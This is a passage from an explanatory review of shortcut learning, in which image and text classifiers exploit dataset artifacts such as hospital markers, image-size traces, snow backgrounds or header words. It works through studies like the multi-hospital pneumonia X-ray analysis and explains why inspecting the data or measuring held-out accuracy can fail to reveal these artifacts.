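Vasudeva and colleagues then retrained only the final layer of each network, on data in which the digit no longer predicted the label. Worst-case accuracy rose to 71 percent for gradient descent and 85 percent for Adam, so the earlier layers had extracted information about the vehicles that the outputs hardly used. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, got networks to extract more of this information by training them in successive rounds with a modified form of gradient descent. The networks in these experiments can evidently represent the harder signal, but ordinary training does little to make them use it.

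### Why a partial correlation is enough

Simplicity does not explain every case, because classifiers can use an artifact that is sometimes wrong even when the valid feature is just as simple and predicts the label perfectly. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses the example of photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, although shape alone would be enough to tell the animals apart. The paper identifies two reasons why classifiers still use the artifact, and proves for linear classifiers on a restricted class of tasks that the artifact has no lasting effect when neither applies.

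One reason has to do with how hard it is to fit many examples. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a classifier needs larger weights to separate a larger set of pictures by shape, perhaps because a larger set includes more awkward cases. Gradient descent tends over time towards the classifier that separates the classes with the smallest weights. It can keep them small by using the background for the many typical pictures and fitting shape mainly to the few counterexamples. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to separate the counterexamples by shape, divided by the size needed for all the pictures. If the background is coded as +1 or −1 and every picture must be on the right side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1, the weight on the background satisfies

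$$w_{\text{background}} \geq 1 - 2\sqrt{r}.$$

With $r = 0.04$, the weight is at least 0.6, so switching the background changes the score by at least 1.2. This is enough to misclassify a picture with a margin of 1. The counterexamples in the training set do not prevent this. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) notes that a network can easily overfit a handful of counterexamples and keep using the shortcut for everything else.

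The other reason is that training is slow to undo its early reliance on the background. At the start, every example has about the same influence. If the background matches the label in a share $p$ of the pictures, the first steps change the background's weight by an amount proportional to $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is 0.8 when $p = 0.9$. Later steps can reverse this, but they shrink as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the background's share of the output declines in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. At that rate, the share at step 1,000 would not halve until roughly step one million.

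Researchers tested this explanation with neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images and added an artifact that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other, so that it predicted nothing overall. They then duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second ten to one. The duplicates added no new images, and fitting them required no larger weights. But networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the artifact, for both handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

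More training data can make a classifier either less or more likely to rely on an artifact. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length is the number of bits needed to describe a rule plus the number needed to correct its predictions for each example. If a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and 0.3 bits per example to correct, and a valid rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and 0.1 bits per example to correct, the shortcut gives the shorter total up to 4,500 examples, and the valid rule does beyond that. But if recognising where each example came from would improve the predictions further, a complicated rule that does so will give a shorter total than the valid rule once there is enough data.

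Marty and colleagues looked for these switches in networks that classified handwritten digits as small or large. The digits' colours partly matched the label, and some experiments added watermarks specific to each image's source. The networks relied on colour when they had little data and on the digit's shape when they had more. Where the watermarks were informative, the networks switched from shape to watermarks when given still more data. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across experiments. The images were partly artificial, and their features were neatly separable, unlike those of most real images. Still, a large medical dataset pooled from several hospitals has the elements needed for a similar switch from the features of the disease to marks of the source.

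### Pneumonia at two hospitals

Much of the best evidence from real data comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2 percent of the NIH images and 1.0 percent of the Indiana images.

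Zech and colleagues give two likely reasons for the high rate at Mount Sinai. Most of its images came from portable scanners, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that extracted labels from the hospital's radiology reports also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

The difference between the two larger collections makes the hospital itself a strong predictor. Consider a rule that gives every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image and ignores the lungs. Mount Sinai had 14,515 images with pneumonia and 27,881 without, and NIH had 1,353 with and 110,767 without. Mount Sinai therefore contributed a share $a = 14{,}515/15{,}868 = 0.915$ of the positives and $b = 27{,}881/138{,}648 = 0.201$ of the negatives. The rule ranks a random pair correctly when the positive is from Mount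 Sinai and the negative from NIH, and ties when both are from the same place:

$$\text{AUC} = a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b) \approx 0.857.$$

Zech and colleagues reported 0.861 for such a rule on their test images, which came from a fifth of the patients.

They then trained networks on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, and tested each network on patients it had not been trained on. The Indiana images served as an external test set for all three.

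| Training images | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The jointly trained network reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Within each hospital, it did hardly better than the network trained on that hospital alone. Its high pooled score came mostly from comparisons between the hospitals. In about 73 percent of all pairs of a positive and a negative image, the positive is from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH, and the scores imply that the network ranked about 98 percent or more of those pairs correctly. The same calculation gives only about 90 percent for the network trained on Mount Sinai images alone, which could not have learned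 that the hospitals had different rates of positives.

Pooling did not clearly harm performance in Indiana, where the joint network's AUC was 0.815, higher than that of either single-hospital network. But only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885. The pooled test was misleading because it gave an AUC of 0.931, which the network did not reach in Indiana or within either hospital it was trained on.

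Hospitals differ in many ways besides their pneumonia rates, so Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied only the rates. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5 percent while changing how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The table also gives the AUC of a rule that predicts pneumonia from the hospital alone, calculated with the formula above.

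| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | Hospital-only rule | Network, both hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from its own hospitals. As the rates diverged in either direction, its internal AUC rose, reaching 0.899 at the extreme, while its external AUC fell as low as 0.641. The internal rise is well established, but the external fall is less certain because the confidence intervals for Indiana are wide and overlap. Even so, the experiment comes close to showing cause and effect, because the gap between internal and external results changed when the researchers changed the strength of the correlation.

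A classifier can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side were especially informative, but covering them would not have hidden the source. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

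Training and testing at a single hospital does not remove the problem either. A network correctly identified the department for every portable X-ray in a Mount Sinai test set, which had 5,805 images from the inpatient wards and 449 from the emergency department. Pneumonia was present in 41.1 percent of the ward images and 32.8 percent of the emergency ones. Zech and colleagues found only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers. The hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white, and with distinctive text.

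A network that can recognise an image's source may not rely on it for diagnosis. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) examined 11 large pretrained networks that convert pictures of blood cells into lists of numbers. From those numbers, a simple classifier could identify which of four scanners had produced a picture with at least 99 percent accuracy. How easily it identified the scanner did not predict how much performance dropped on other datasets, but all 11 networks were so close to perfect that there was little variation to compare. A classifier must be able to recognise the source to use this kind of shortcut, but the experiment with different pneumonia rates is better evidence that a classifier did use it.

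### When the artifact works everywhere

Some artifacts still predict the label at new hospitals but make a classifier useless for its purpose. For example, a classifier that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs might do well on X-rays from many hospitals, because they all use the same treatment. Zech and colleagues point out that if an emergency department used this classifier, it might report normal lungs for patients arriving with a collapsed lung, who need the diagnosis but do not have a drain yet.

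## Why does looking at the examples not reveal it?

Ribeiro and colleagues described correlations created by data collection as very difficult to identify from the raw data. This could be because the correlation is too weak to notice without counting, because people cannot perceive the signal, or because they can perceive it but never think to look for it. Chest drains, however, are easy to see on an X-ray, and a radiologist who looked through a few dozen images labelled as pneumothorax would probably notice how many contained one.

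### Every example can be correct

Suppose a fence appears in 20 percent of the wolf photographs in a training set and 10 percent of the husky photographs, perhaps because many of the wolves live in zoos. No single picture looks wrong, because every animal has the right label and fences are ordinary in photographs. The odds ratio for a fence in wolf pictures compared with husky pictures is only 2.25. Most of the wolf pictures have no fence, and if the classes are equally large, a third of the pictures with a fence show huskies.

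Someone who looks at 20 photographs of each animal will see, on average, a fence in four of the wolf photographs and two of the husky photographs. But small samples vary so much that in about a quarter of them, fences will appear in at least as many husky photographs as wolf photographs.

A standard formula gives the number of examples per class that a statistical test needs to detect such a difference:

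$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of each class that have the feature. The accepted risk of a false alarm is $\alpha$, and the power, $1-\beta$, is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The value $z_q$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $q$. For a 5 percent risk and 80 percent power, the two values are 1.960 and 0.842, so

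$$n = \frac{(1.960+0.842)^2 \times (0.16+0.09)}{0.01} \approx 197.$$

So about 200 photographs per class are enough for someone who already suspects fences. Someone with no particular suspicion has to test many features. With 10,000 features, a 5 percent risk of a false alarm on each test would produce about 500 false alarms even if no feature had a real association with the label. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the accepted risk by the number of tests, which gives 0.000005 per test. The first $z$ value then rises to 4.565, and $n$ rises to about 730 photographs per class.

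Testing 10,000 features instead of one thus requires less than four times as many examples. Weaker correlations require more examples. If fences appeared in 15 percent of the wolf pictures instead of 20, testing one feature would take about 680 examples and testing 10,000 would take about 2,540. Many datasets are still large enough.

Getting the list of features is harder than the calculation, which assumes that somebody has already recorded, for every photograph, whether each of the 10,000 features is present. With text, a program can do this by counting words. Photographs don't come with a list of their contents, and people can only record features they have thought of. A program that has the right list can find a weak correlation much more easily than a person leafing through examples can.

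When a dataset records the relevant feature, counting how often it occurs with each label can reveal a correlation that no single image shows. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026) analysed 112,104 chest X-rays from the NIH collection. The odds of a label for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, were more than three times as high when the X-ray was taken from the front rather than the back. Four other findings, including an enlarged heart, were also more common in X-rays taken from the front. The associations remained after adjustment for age and sex. Some of this probably reflects real illness, since X-rays are often taken from the front when patients can't stand up, and these patients tend to be sicker.

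### Signals that people cannot perceive

Counting works only for features that somebody can recognise or measure. Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital from most regions of a chest X-ray, including regions without any marker. Researchers have found much the same with ordinary photographs, on which they also tested people.

The experiments go back to *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011), which introduced "Name That Dataset", a game where the player has to say which collection a photograph comes from. A simple classifier trained on 1,000 images from each of 12 collections identified the right collection for 39 percent of new images, compared with 8 percent for guessing.

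People did well too. Torralba and Efros report that most people in their labs got more than 75 percent right, and that the winner made no mistakes when attendees played the game at a 2011 conference. These scores are not comparable with the classifier's, because the labs' version used the three images from each collection that the classifier had found most distinctive, and the players knew the field. Some of the differences were also easy to describe. Among pictures of cars, one collection tended towards side views and another had many racing cars.

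Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with three much larger and more varied collections of internet images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A modern network identified the source of 84.7 percent of new images, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. Even a tiny network with about 7,000 parameters reached 72.4 percent.

Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning then tried the task on 100 images each, with no time limit and as many labelled examples as they wanted to browse. They averaged 45.4 percent, and only two got more than half right. The 14 who had done research in computer vision did no better than the rest. This is fairly direct evidence that people can miss such differences when looking at raw data, because the volunteers knew that a difference existed and had labelled examples, but still found only a small part of what the network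 used.

Liu and He tested whether the network relied on technical traces, such as those left by image compression. They retrained it on images they had blurred, shrunk, recoloured or added noise to. Accuracy stayed between 68 and 81 percent, so they concluded that such traces were not the main explanation.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that these changes did not remove a more durable trace. The collections differ in the typical size of their images. Developers resize all images to the same dimensions before training, which leaves patterns in the pixels that depend on the original size. To test this explanation, they gave trained networks computer-generated textures with no content. When the textures started at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks classified 75 to 83 percent of them as DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a size more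 typical of CC, the networks classified 49 to 57 percent as CC.

In another experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each image, enlarged it again, and kept only the difference between the result and the original. Networks trained on these differences identified the correct collection 88 to 89 percent of the time, slightly more often than networks trained on the images themselves. The networks may still have used some of the images' content, because resizing blurs fine edges and the differences therefore probably contain faint outlines of objects.

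Saleknia and Sabokrou also sorted the images into three groups by content, using a pretrained network that should be fairly insensitive to resizing. Because the groups matched the collections only 47 percent of the time, Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections hardly differ in content. That seems too strong, since a simple classifier trained on the same network's outputs identified the correct collection 67 percent of the time, and two collections can differ in content without falling into separate groups. But there is little doubt from the textures that the networks had learned to use traces of image size.

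### Race, diet and scattered pixels

Medical images can contain information that doctors do not expect. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on images from hospitals outside the training data.

The researchers then degraded the images to find where the information was. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels, and predictions were still better than chance at 4 by 4. Networks also did well on images filtered to leave only fine detail, even though the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

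In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) also divided each X-ray into nine parts. Removing any one part hardly affected how well a network could identify race. Networks trained on a single part distinguished White patients from others with an AUC between 0.60 and 0.88, so there was no single place where a radiologist could have looked for the signal.

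The evidence about people is weaker here than in Liu and He's experiment. Gichoya and colleagues say radiologists widely believe that recognising race from such images is almost impossible, but they report no test of whether radiologists can do it.

It is also unclear how much of the signal comes from data collection. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and build together reached 0.65. Gichoya and colleagues argue that local habits in taking X-rays can't explain the result either, because the networks also worked at other hospitals. But later research reviewed in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) found that beam direction and other technical settings contribute substantially, and that the number of pixels of each shade of grey is enough to predict race.

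Studies differ in how accurately networks predicted race from heart scans. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted race from ultrasound videos less accurately than they predicted age or sex, did not transfer well between institutions, and seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) reports very accurate predictions from magnetic resonance images, even after the heart was removed from the images. The networks responded most to fat under the skin and to flaws in the images.

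This does not prove that diagnostic classifiers use race. Sutariya and Petersen cite work in which a chest X-ray classifier's internal representations contained about as much information on race as those of a network trained on everyday photographs. But if the way images are collected links race to a diagnosis, a classifier could learn that link, and people checking the images would probably not notice.

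Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) deliberately chose absurd targets. They trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project, and numbered more than 25,000 according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The researchers' institution, Dartmouth Health, calls the accuracy surprising, while Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, calls it moderate. Even moderate accuracy needs an explanation, because the task should be impossible.

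Where and when an X-ray was taken may give clues to the patient's diet. In a companion paper, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between the project's clinical centres. If eating habits also differed, a network that could recognise the centre could use it to help predict a patient's diet. Healthcare in Europe quotes Hill as saying that the algorithm could even learn the year in which an X-ray was taken. A doctor studying the knees would find nothing wrong with them, because the relevant difference is in how and where the project recorded them.

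Networks can also classify pictures from fragments that mean nothing to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) studied CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They blacked out pixels in steps, each time choosing those the network needed least, until only 5 percent of each photograph remained. The networks classified the remaining pixels as accurately as the full photographs, and with slightly more confidence, although people could see nothing meaningful in them. New networks trained only on these pixels were nearly as accurate as those trained on whole photographs. Keeping 10 percent of the pixels gave a similar result on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

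Carter and colleagues conclude that the photographs contain statistical patterns that are valid within the collection but meaningless to people. But a trained network's confidence determined which pixels were kept, so the arrangement of those pixels may itself reveal the class that network predicted, and a new network could learn from it. One network classified 94.8 percent of images correctly from the pixels it had selected, but a second network of the same design got only 25.8 percent right from those same pixels. The experiment is therefore better evidence that networks can use inputs that people find meaningless than that CIFAR-10 contains any particular hidden artifact.

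### People look for what they expect

People can see differences in image size. Saleknia and Sabokrou print nine photographs from YFCC and CC at their true relative sizes, and argue that this makes the two collections almost trivial to tell apart. But when Liu and He asked their volunteers what they had relied on, most named things shown in the pictures, such as people, scenery, cartoons and white backgrounds. Two mentioned high resolution as a sign of YFCC, and one mentioned low resolution as a sign of CC.

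Specialists can also miss what is in plain view. Some researchers compared X-rays of mostly adult COVID-19 patients with those of the Guangzhou children and overlooked the difference in age. They were looking for signs of lung disease, and each child's X-ray was a good image of a child's lungs.

Listing suspected artifacts in advance does not necessarily solve the problem. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, had good reason to think that skin-cancer classifiers were using something other than the lesion. In an earlier study, their group had covered the lesion with a black box that hid at least 70 percent of the image. A network trained on what remained still reached an AUC of 0.711, against 0.863 for the full images. When Bissoto and colleagues also replaced the visible background with an average of all the training images, the AUC fell to 0.598.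 The background therefore contained useful information, although some of it, such as the condition of the surrounding skin, may have been medically relevant.

Researchers picked seven likely artifacts in images of skin lesions: dark corners, hair, the edges of gel applied to the skin, bubbles in that gel, rulers, ink marks, and patches stuck to the skin. They recorded by hand which of these appeared in each of 2,594 images from one collection and 872 from another. All seven correlated only modestly with whether the lesion was malignant.

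Bissoto and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. One is that the network combines many weak correlations into a strong one. The other, which they find more likely, is that the cause is differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see.

Finding that each artifact correlates only weakly with the label does not rule out artifacts as the explanation, because many weak correlations could together predict the label well. Suppose a feature appears in 20 percent of one class and 10 percent of the other, and the classes are equally large. Its correlation with the label is a modest 0.14, and it gives an AUC of 0.55. With seven such features, all independent of one another, counting how many an image contained would give an AUC of about 0.69. With 25, the AUC would be about 0.84. Real artifacts are rarely independent, since a doctor who lays down a ruler may also draw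 on the skin, so the true gain would probably be smaller.

The networks were able to use the artifacts. Classifiers that Bissoto and colleagues trained to detect each of the seven did well even with 90 percent of the image covered. But the study can't show whether people had overlooked some other visible artifact or whether there was nothing more to see. The children's X-rays are clearer evidence for the role of expectation.

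### Artifacts that are plain to see

Some artifacts are obvious once someone asks about them. Anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a ruler, a metal tag or a watermark, and can check a few hundred examples in an afternoon. Carter and colleagues similarly contrast their scattered pixels with the human-readable source tags that other researchers had found in photographs.

These artifacts are easy to check for, partly because they have names. A person can tell from a single image whether a ruler is present. But an unusual distribution of grey shades has no everyday name, and it doesn't make any single image look unusual.

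A stronger correlation also takes fewer images to notice. In the imaginary hospital, the metal tag appeared in 90 percent of one class and 10 percent of the other, for which the sample-size formula gives about three images per class. The formula is not reliable for such small numbers, but a doctor who compared a dozen films of each class would typically find about eleven tags in one group and one in the other. A dozen images of each class would reveal almost nothing about the fences.

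People can miss even a strong correlation with an object they could easily name if they look at the examples in random order or while thinking about the diagnosis. Sorting the examples by label, hospital or date makes such a pattern much easier to see, but people need a reason to sort them that way. Zech and colleagues noticed the inverted colours of Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays only after a network had classified the X-rays by department, which gave them a reason to look for a difference.

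## Why do predictions and test accuracy not reveal it?

Developers can also read a trained classifier's predictions and measure its accuracy on held-out data, but both can look normal even when the classifier relies on a shortcut. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of wolf and husky photographs, with snow behind 95 percent of the wolves and 5 percent of the huskies. One classifier judges by the snow alone. Another judges by the animal and gets 95 percent of photographs right, whatever the background. Both would score about 95 percent on held-out photographs from this collection.

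| Test photographs | Classifier that uses only snow | Classifier that judges the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set | 95% | 95% |
| Snow equally common behind both animals | 50% | 95% |
| Counterexamples only | 0% | 95% |

Reading a few predictions doesn't help much either. Ten random predictions from either classifier have about a 60 percent chance of containing no mistakes ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$) and only about a 9 percent chance of containing two or more. On 1,000 held-out photographs, each classifier makes about 50 mistakes. The snow classifier's mistakes are exactly the 50 counterexamples, while the other classifier's are scattered and include only two or three counterexamples. Someone who looked at all 50 of the snow classifier's mistakes together might well see the pattern, but few people would see it from one or two.

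The snow classifier's confidence doesn't reveal its reliance on snow. If it assigns a probability of 95 percent to every answer, its confidence matches its accuracy on held-out data, where 95 percent of its answers are correct. But it assigns the same probability to its answers on the counterexamples, which are wrong.

More generally, let $q$ be the share of counterexamples in the test set, $c$ the accuracy on them, and $a$ the accuracy on all other examples. Then

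$$\text{accuracy} = (1-q)\,a + q\,c.$$

With $q = 0.05$, a classifier that fails on every counterexample is only five percentage points less accurate than one that gets them all right. A small gain on the typical examples can make up for most of that loss. For example, a classifier that gets 99.5 percent of the typical photographs right and only 20 percent of the counterexamples is 95.5 percent accurate overall, which is better than the classifier that judges the animal.

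If the artifact always matches the label, $q$ is zero and the held-out score does not measure performance on counterexamples. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022) demonstrates this with two classifiers that tell cats from dogs, one of them trained on data in which every cat picture had a watermark. On 50 test images with the same watermarks, the two classifiers make nearly the same predictions. On images without watermarks, the classifier trained on watermarked cats labels almost every animal a dog.

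Predictions on the training examples are even less informative, because a network can memorise the counterexamples. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) studied this on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which the background usually matches the type of bird. After ordinary training, a network had high average accuracy but got only 57.3 percent right in the worst combination of bird and background. By the end of training, its loss no longer separated the counterexamples from the other training examples. Kumar could still identify many of them by altering every image in the same way, because this changed the network's answer far more often for counterexamples. Developers don't normally look at predictions on altered images.

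Measuring accuracy separately on counterexamples would expose the snow classifier, but only if somebody already suspects snow and has enough counterexamples. In all but one of the datasets that Delzer and Bender used, the rare groups had only two examples each. A classifier that guesses between two labels gets both examples right a quarter of the time. If a developer tries 20 such classifiers, the chance that at least one gets both right is over 99 percent. Delzer and Bender found that validation scores considerably overestimated performance on the test data and were sometimes highest for the wrong training settings.

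### The word "Posting"

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity in 20 Newsgroups, a widely used collection of messages from online discussion groups. It classified 94 percent of the held-out messages correctly. One of the words it relied on was "Posting", which is part of the message header. The word appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. If the two classes were equally large, a rule that used only this word would be right about 72 percent of the time.

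The held-out messages came from the same groups and had the same kind of header. According to *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023), almost 20 percent of the test messages contain "Posting", and only two of those are in the Christianity class. A classifier that uses the word therefore gains as much accuracy on the test set as on the training set. Removing the headers does not solve the problem, because the classifier then learns to use the names of people who posted often.

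To estimate how well such classifiers would work in real use, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about each subject. They compared the original classifier with one trained after they had removed many of the misleading words by hand.

| Training messages | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who chose by held-out accuracy would pick the classifier that does almost 12 points worse on the web pages. Artifacts account for only part of its fall from 94.0 to 57.3 percent, since web pages also differ from discussion messages in style and content, and even the cleaned classifier lost about 20 points. The comparison between the two classifiers is stronger evidence of the artifacts' effect, because both were of the same type and were tested on the same web pages.

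### What people notice in a classifier's mistakes

Ribeiro and colleagues also cite *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* (Groce, Kulesza and colleagues, 2014) as a sign that looking at raw data is not enough. They say its participants failed to notice the serious problems in 20 Newsgroups even after seeing many mistakes. In the study, 48 people without a computing background checked how a classifier had sorted messages into cars, motorcycles, computers and Christianity. In each ten-minute session, they looked through 200 messages, about 30 of which were misclassified. They found an average of 6.5 mistakes without help and 12.2 when the program highlighted its least confident predictions.

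This only weakly supports Ribeiro and colleagues' point. The participants never saw the atheism messages, in which "Posting" was so common. Their task was to mark predictions as right or wrong, and Groce and colleagues do not report asking them why the classifier made its mistakes. Some participants may have noticed something odd about the data and had no reason to mention it.

In automated experiments, Groce and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which predictions a person should check. Choosing the predictions with the lowest confidence usually found the most mistakes. For one classifier with an error rate of 3.5 percent, 63 percent of the predictions chosen this way were wrong. But this method could not find mistakes made with high confidence. A shortcut is likely to produce such mistakes, because the artifact can be just as clear in an example where it suggests the wrong label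 as in any other.

Automatic estimates of accuracy have a similar weakness. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods that estimate a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabeled data, for instance from its confidence. The methods failed on datasets where an attribute had a strong spurious correlation with the label. They ranked classifiers fairly well on an image collection divided by object type, where the subgroups had no such correlation.

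### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues tested more directly what people notice. They trained a simple classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier used features from an early layer of a pretrained network. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

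They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The other two misclassified a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky on snow as a wolf. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals.

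The students then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which marked the parts of each picture that contributed most to the prediction, and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority vote whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
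| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students' answers before they saw the explanations are the most direct evidence of whether people can find an artifact from raw data and predictions. Fifteen of the 27 students did not mention the snow, although it was in plain view and the ten photographs made it unusually easy to spot. If only 5 percent of photographs were counterexamples, a person would have to look at 40 random predictions, on average, to see two.

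But almost half of the students named the snow after seeing only ten pictures, so this artifact was hardly "very difficult" to identify. All of them also proposed other patterns, so they were less sure than this suggests, but one correct guess among several would be enough to prompt a developer to check it. People couldn't guess an artifact they can't see, such as the traces of image size in large photograph collections.

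The sample is small, but the increase in mentions of snow is too large to attribute to chance. At least 13 students mentioned it only after seeing the explanations, and at most two mentioned it only before. But no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look and the repeated question may account for some of the increase. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because 17 students distrusted the classifier at the start, and two mistakes in ten would be a reason for doubt even without a shortcut.

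### Equal scores, different shortcuts

The two newsgroup classifiers had different held-out scores, although the worse one scored higher. Classifiers can also have the same held-out score and still differ greatly on other data. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated this with reviews of books and DVDs. They added ten artificial features to the training and validation reviews, each appearing in 10 percent of one class and 20 percent of the other. In the test reviews, each feature appeared in 10 percent of both classes.

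They then repeatedly trained pairs of random forests, classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees. They kept pairs whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 points. The validation set had only 320 reviews, so both classifiers in a pair must have got the same number right. Because the researchers searched for such pairs, the experiment shows that these pairs exist but not how common they are.

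D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data. When those classifiers behave differently in use, held-out accuracy can't be used to choose one that works.

They illustrate the idea with the early stage of an epidemic, when infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person is infectious. Early case counts therefore determine only the difference between $\beta$ and $1/D$. For example, $\beta = 0.5$ with $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 10$ both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day. But in the standard model they use, about 23 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about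 40 percent in the second.

D'Amour and colleagues argue that in many cases, a classifier could do equally well without the shortcut, a problem called underspecification. How much the classifier relies on the shortcut then depends on arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. In the earlier case of the metal tag, by contrast, training the classifier again would produce the same shortcut.

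To test this, they trained the same models many times with different random seeds, including 100 versions of BERT for a task in which the model decides which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent. They then measured how much each version relied on stereotypes to match "he" and "she" to professions in sentences where other clues settled the answer. The correlation between a version's pronoun bias for each profession and the actual share of women in that profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A version's accuracy was almost unrelated to its reliance on the stereotype, with a rank correlation of only 0.08.

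The result was similar for MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs. Accuracy on the usual test set varied only from 83.4 to 84.4 percent. It hardly predicted how well a version did on HANS, a test set where two sentences that share many words often don't have the same meaning (rank correlation 0.07).

Their medical example is closer to a data-collection artifact. A network used hospital records to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours in advance. Staff usually take blood samples in the morning as part of a routine set of tests. A sample taken at another hour, or for fewer tests, can mean that staff are already watching the patient closely. The timing may therefore help predict the injury at one hospital but be misleading at another with different routines.

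D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the network, using different random seeds and three types of internal unit. All of them scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100 on held-out data. The researchers then shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the differences between versions grew. Two versions that differed only in their seed reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that changed did not change in both.

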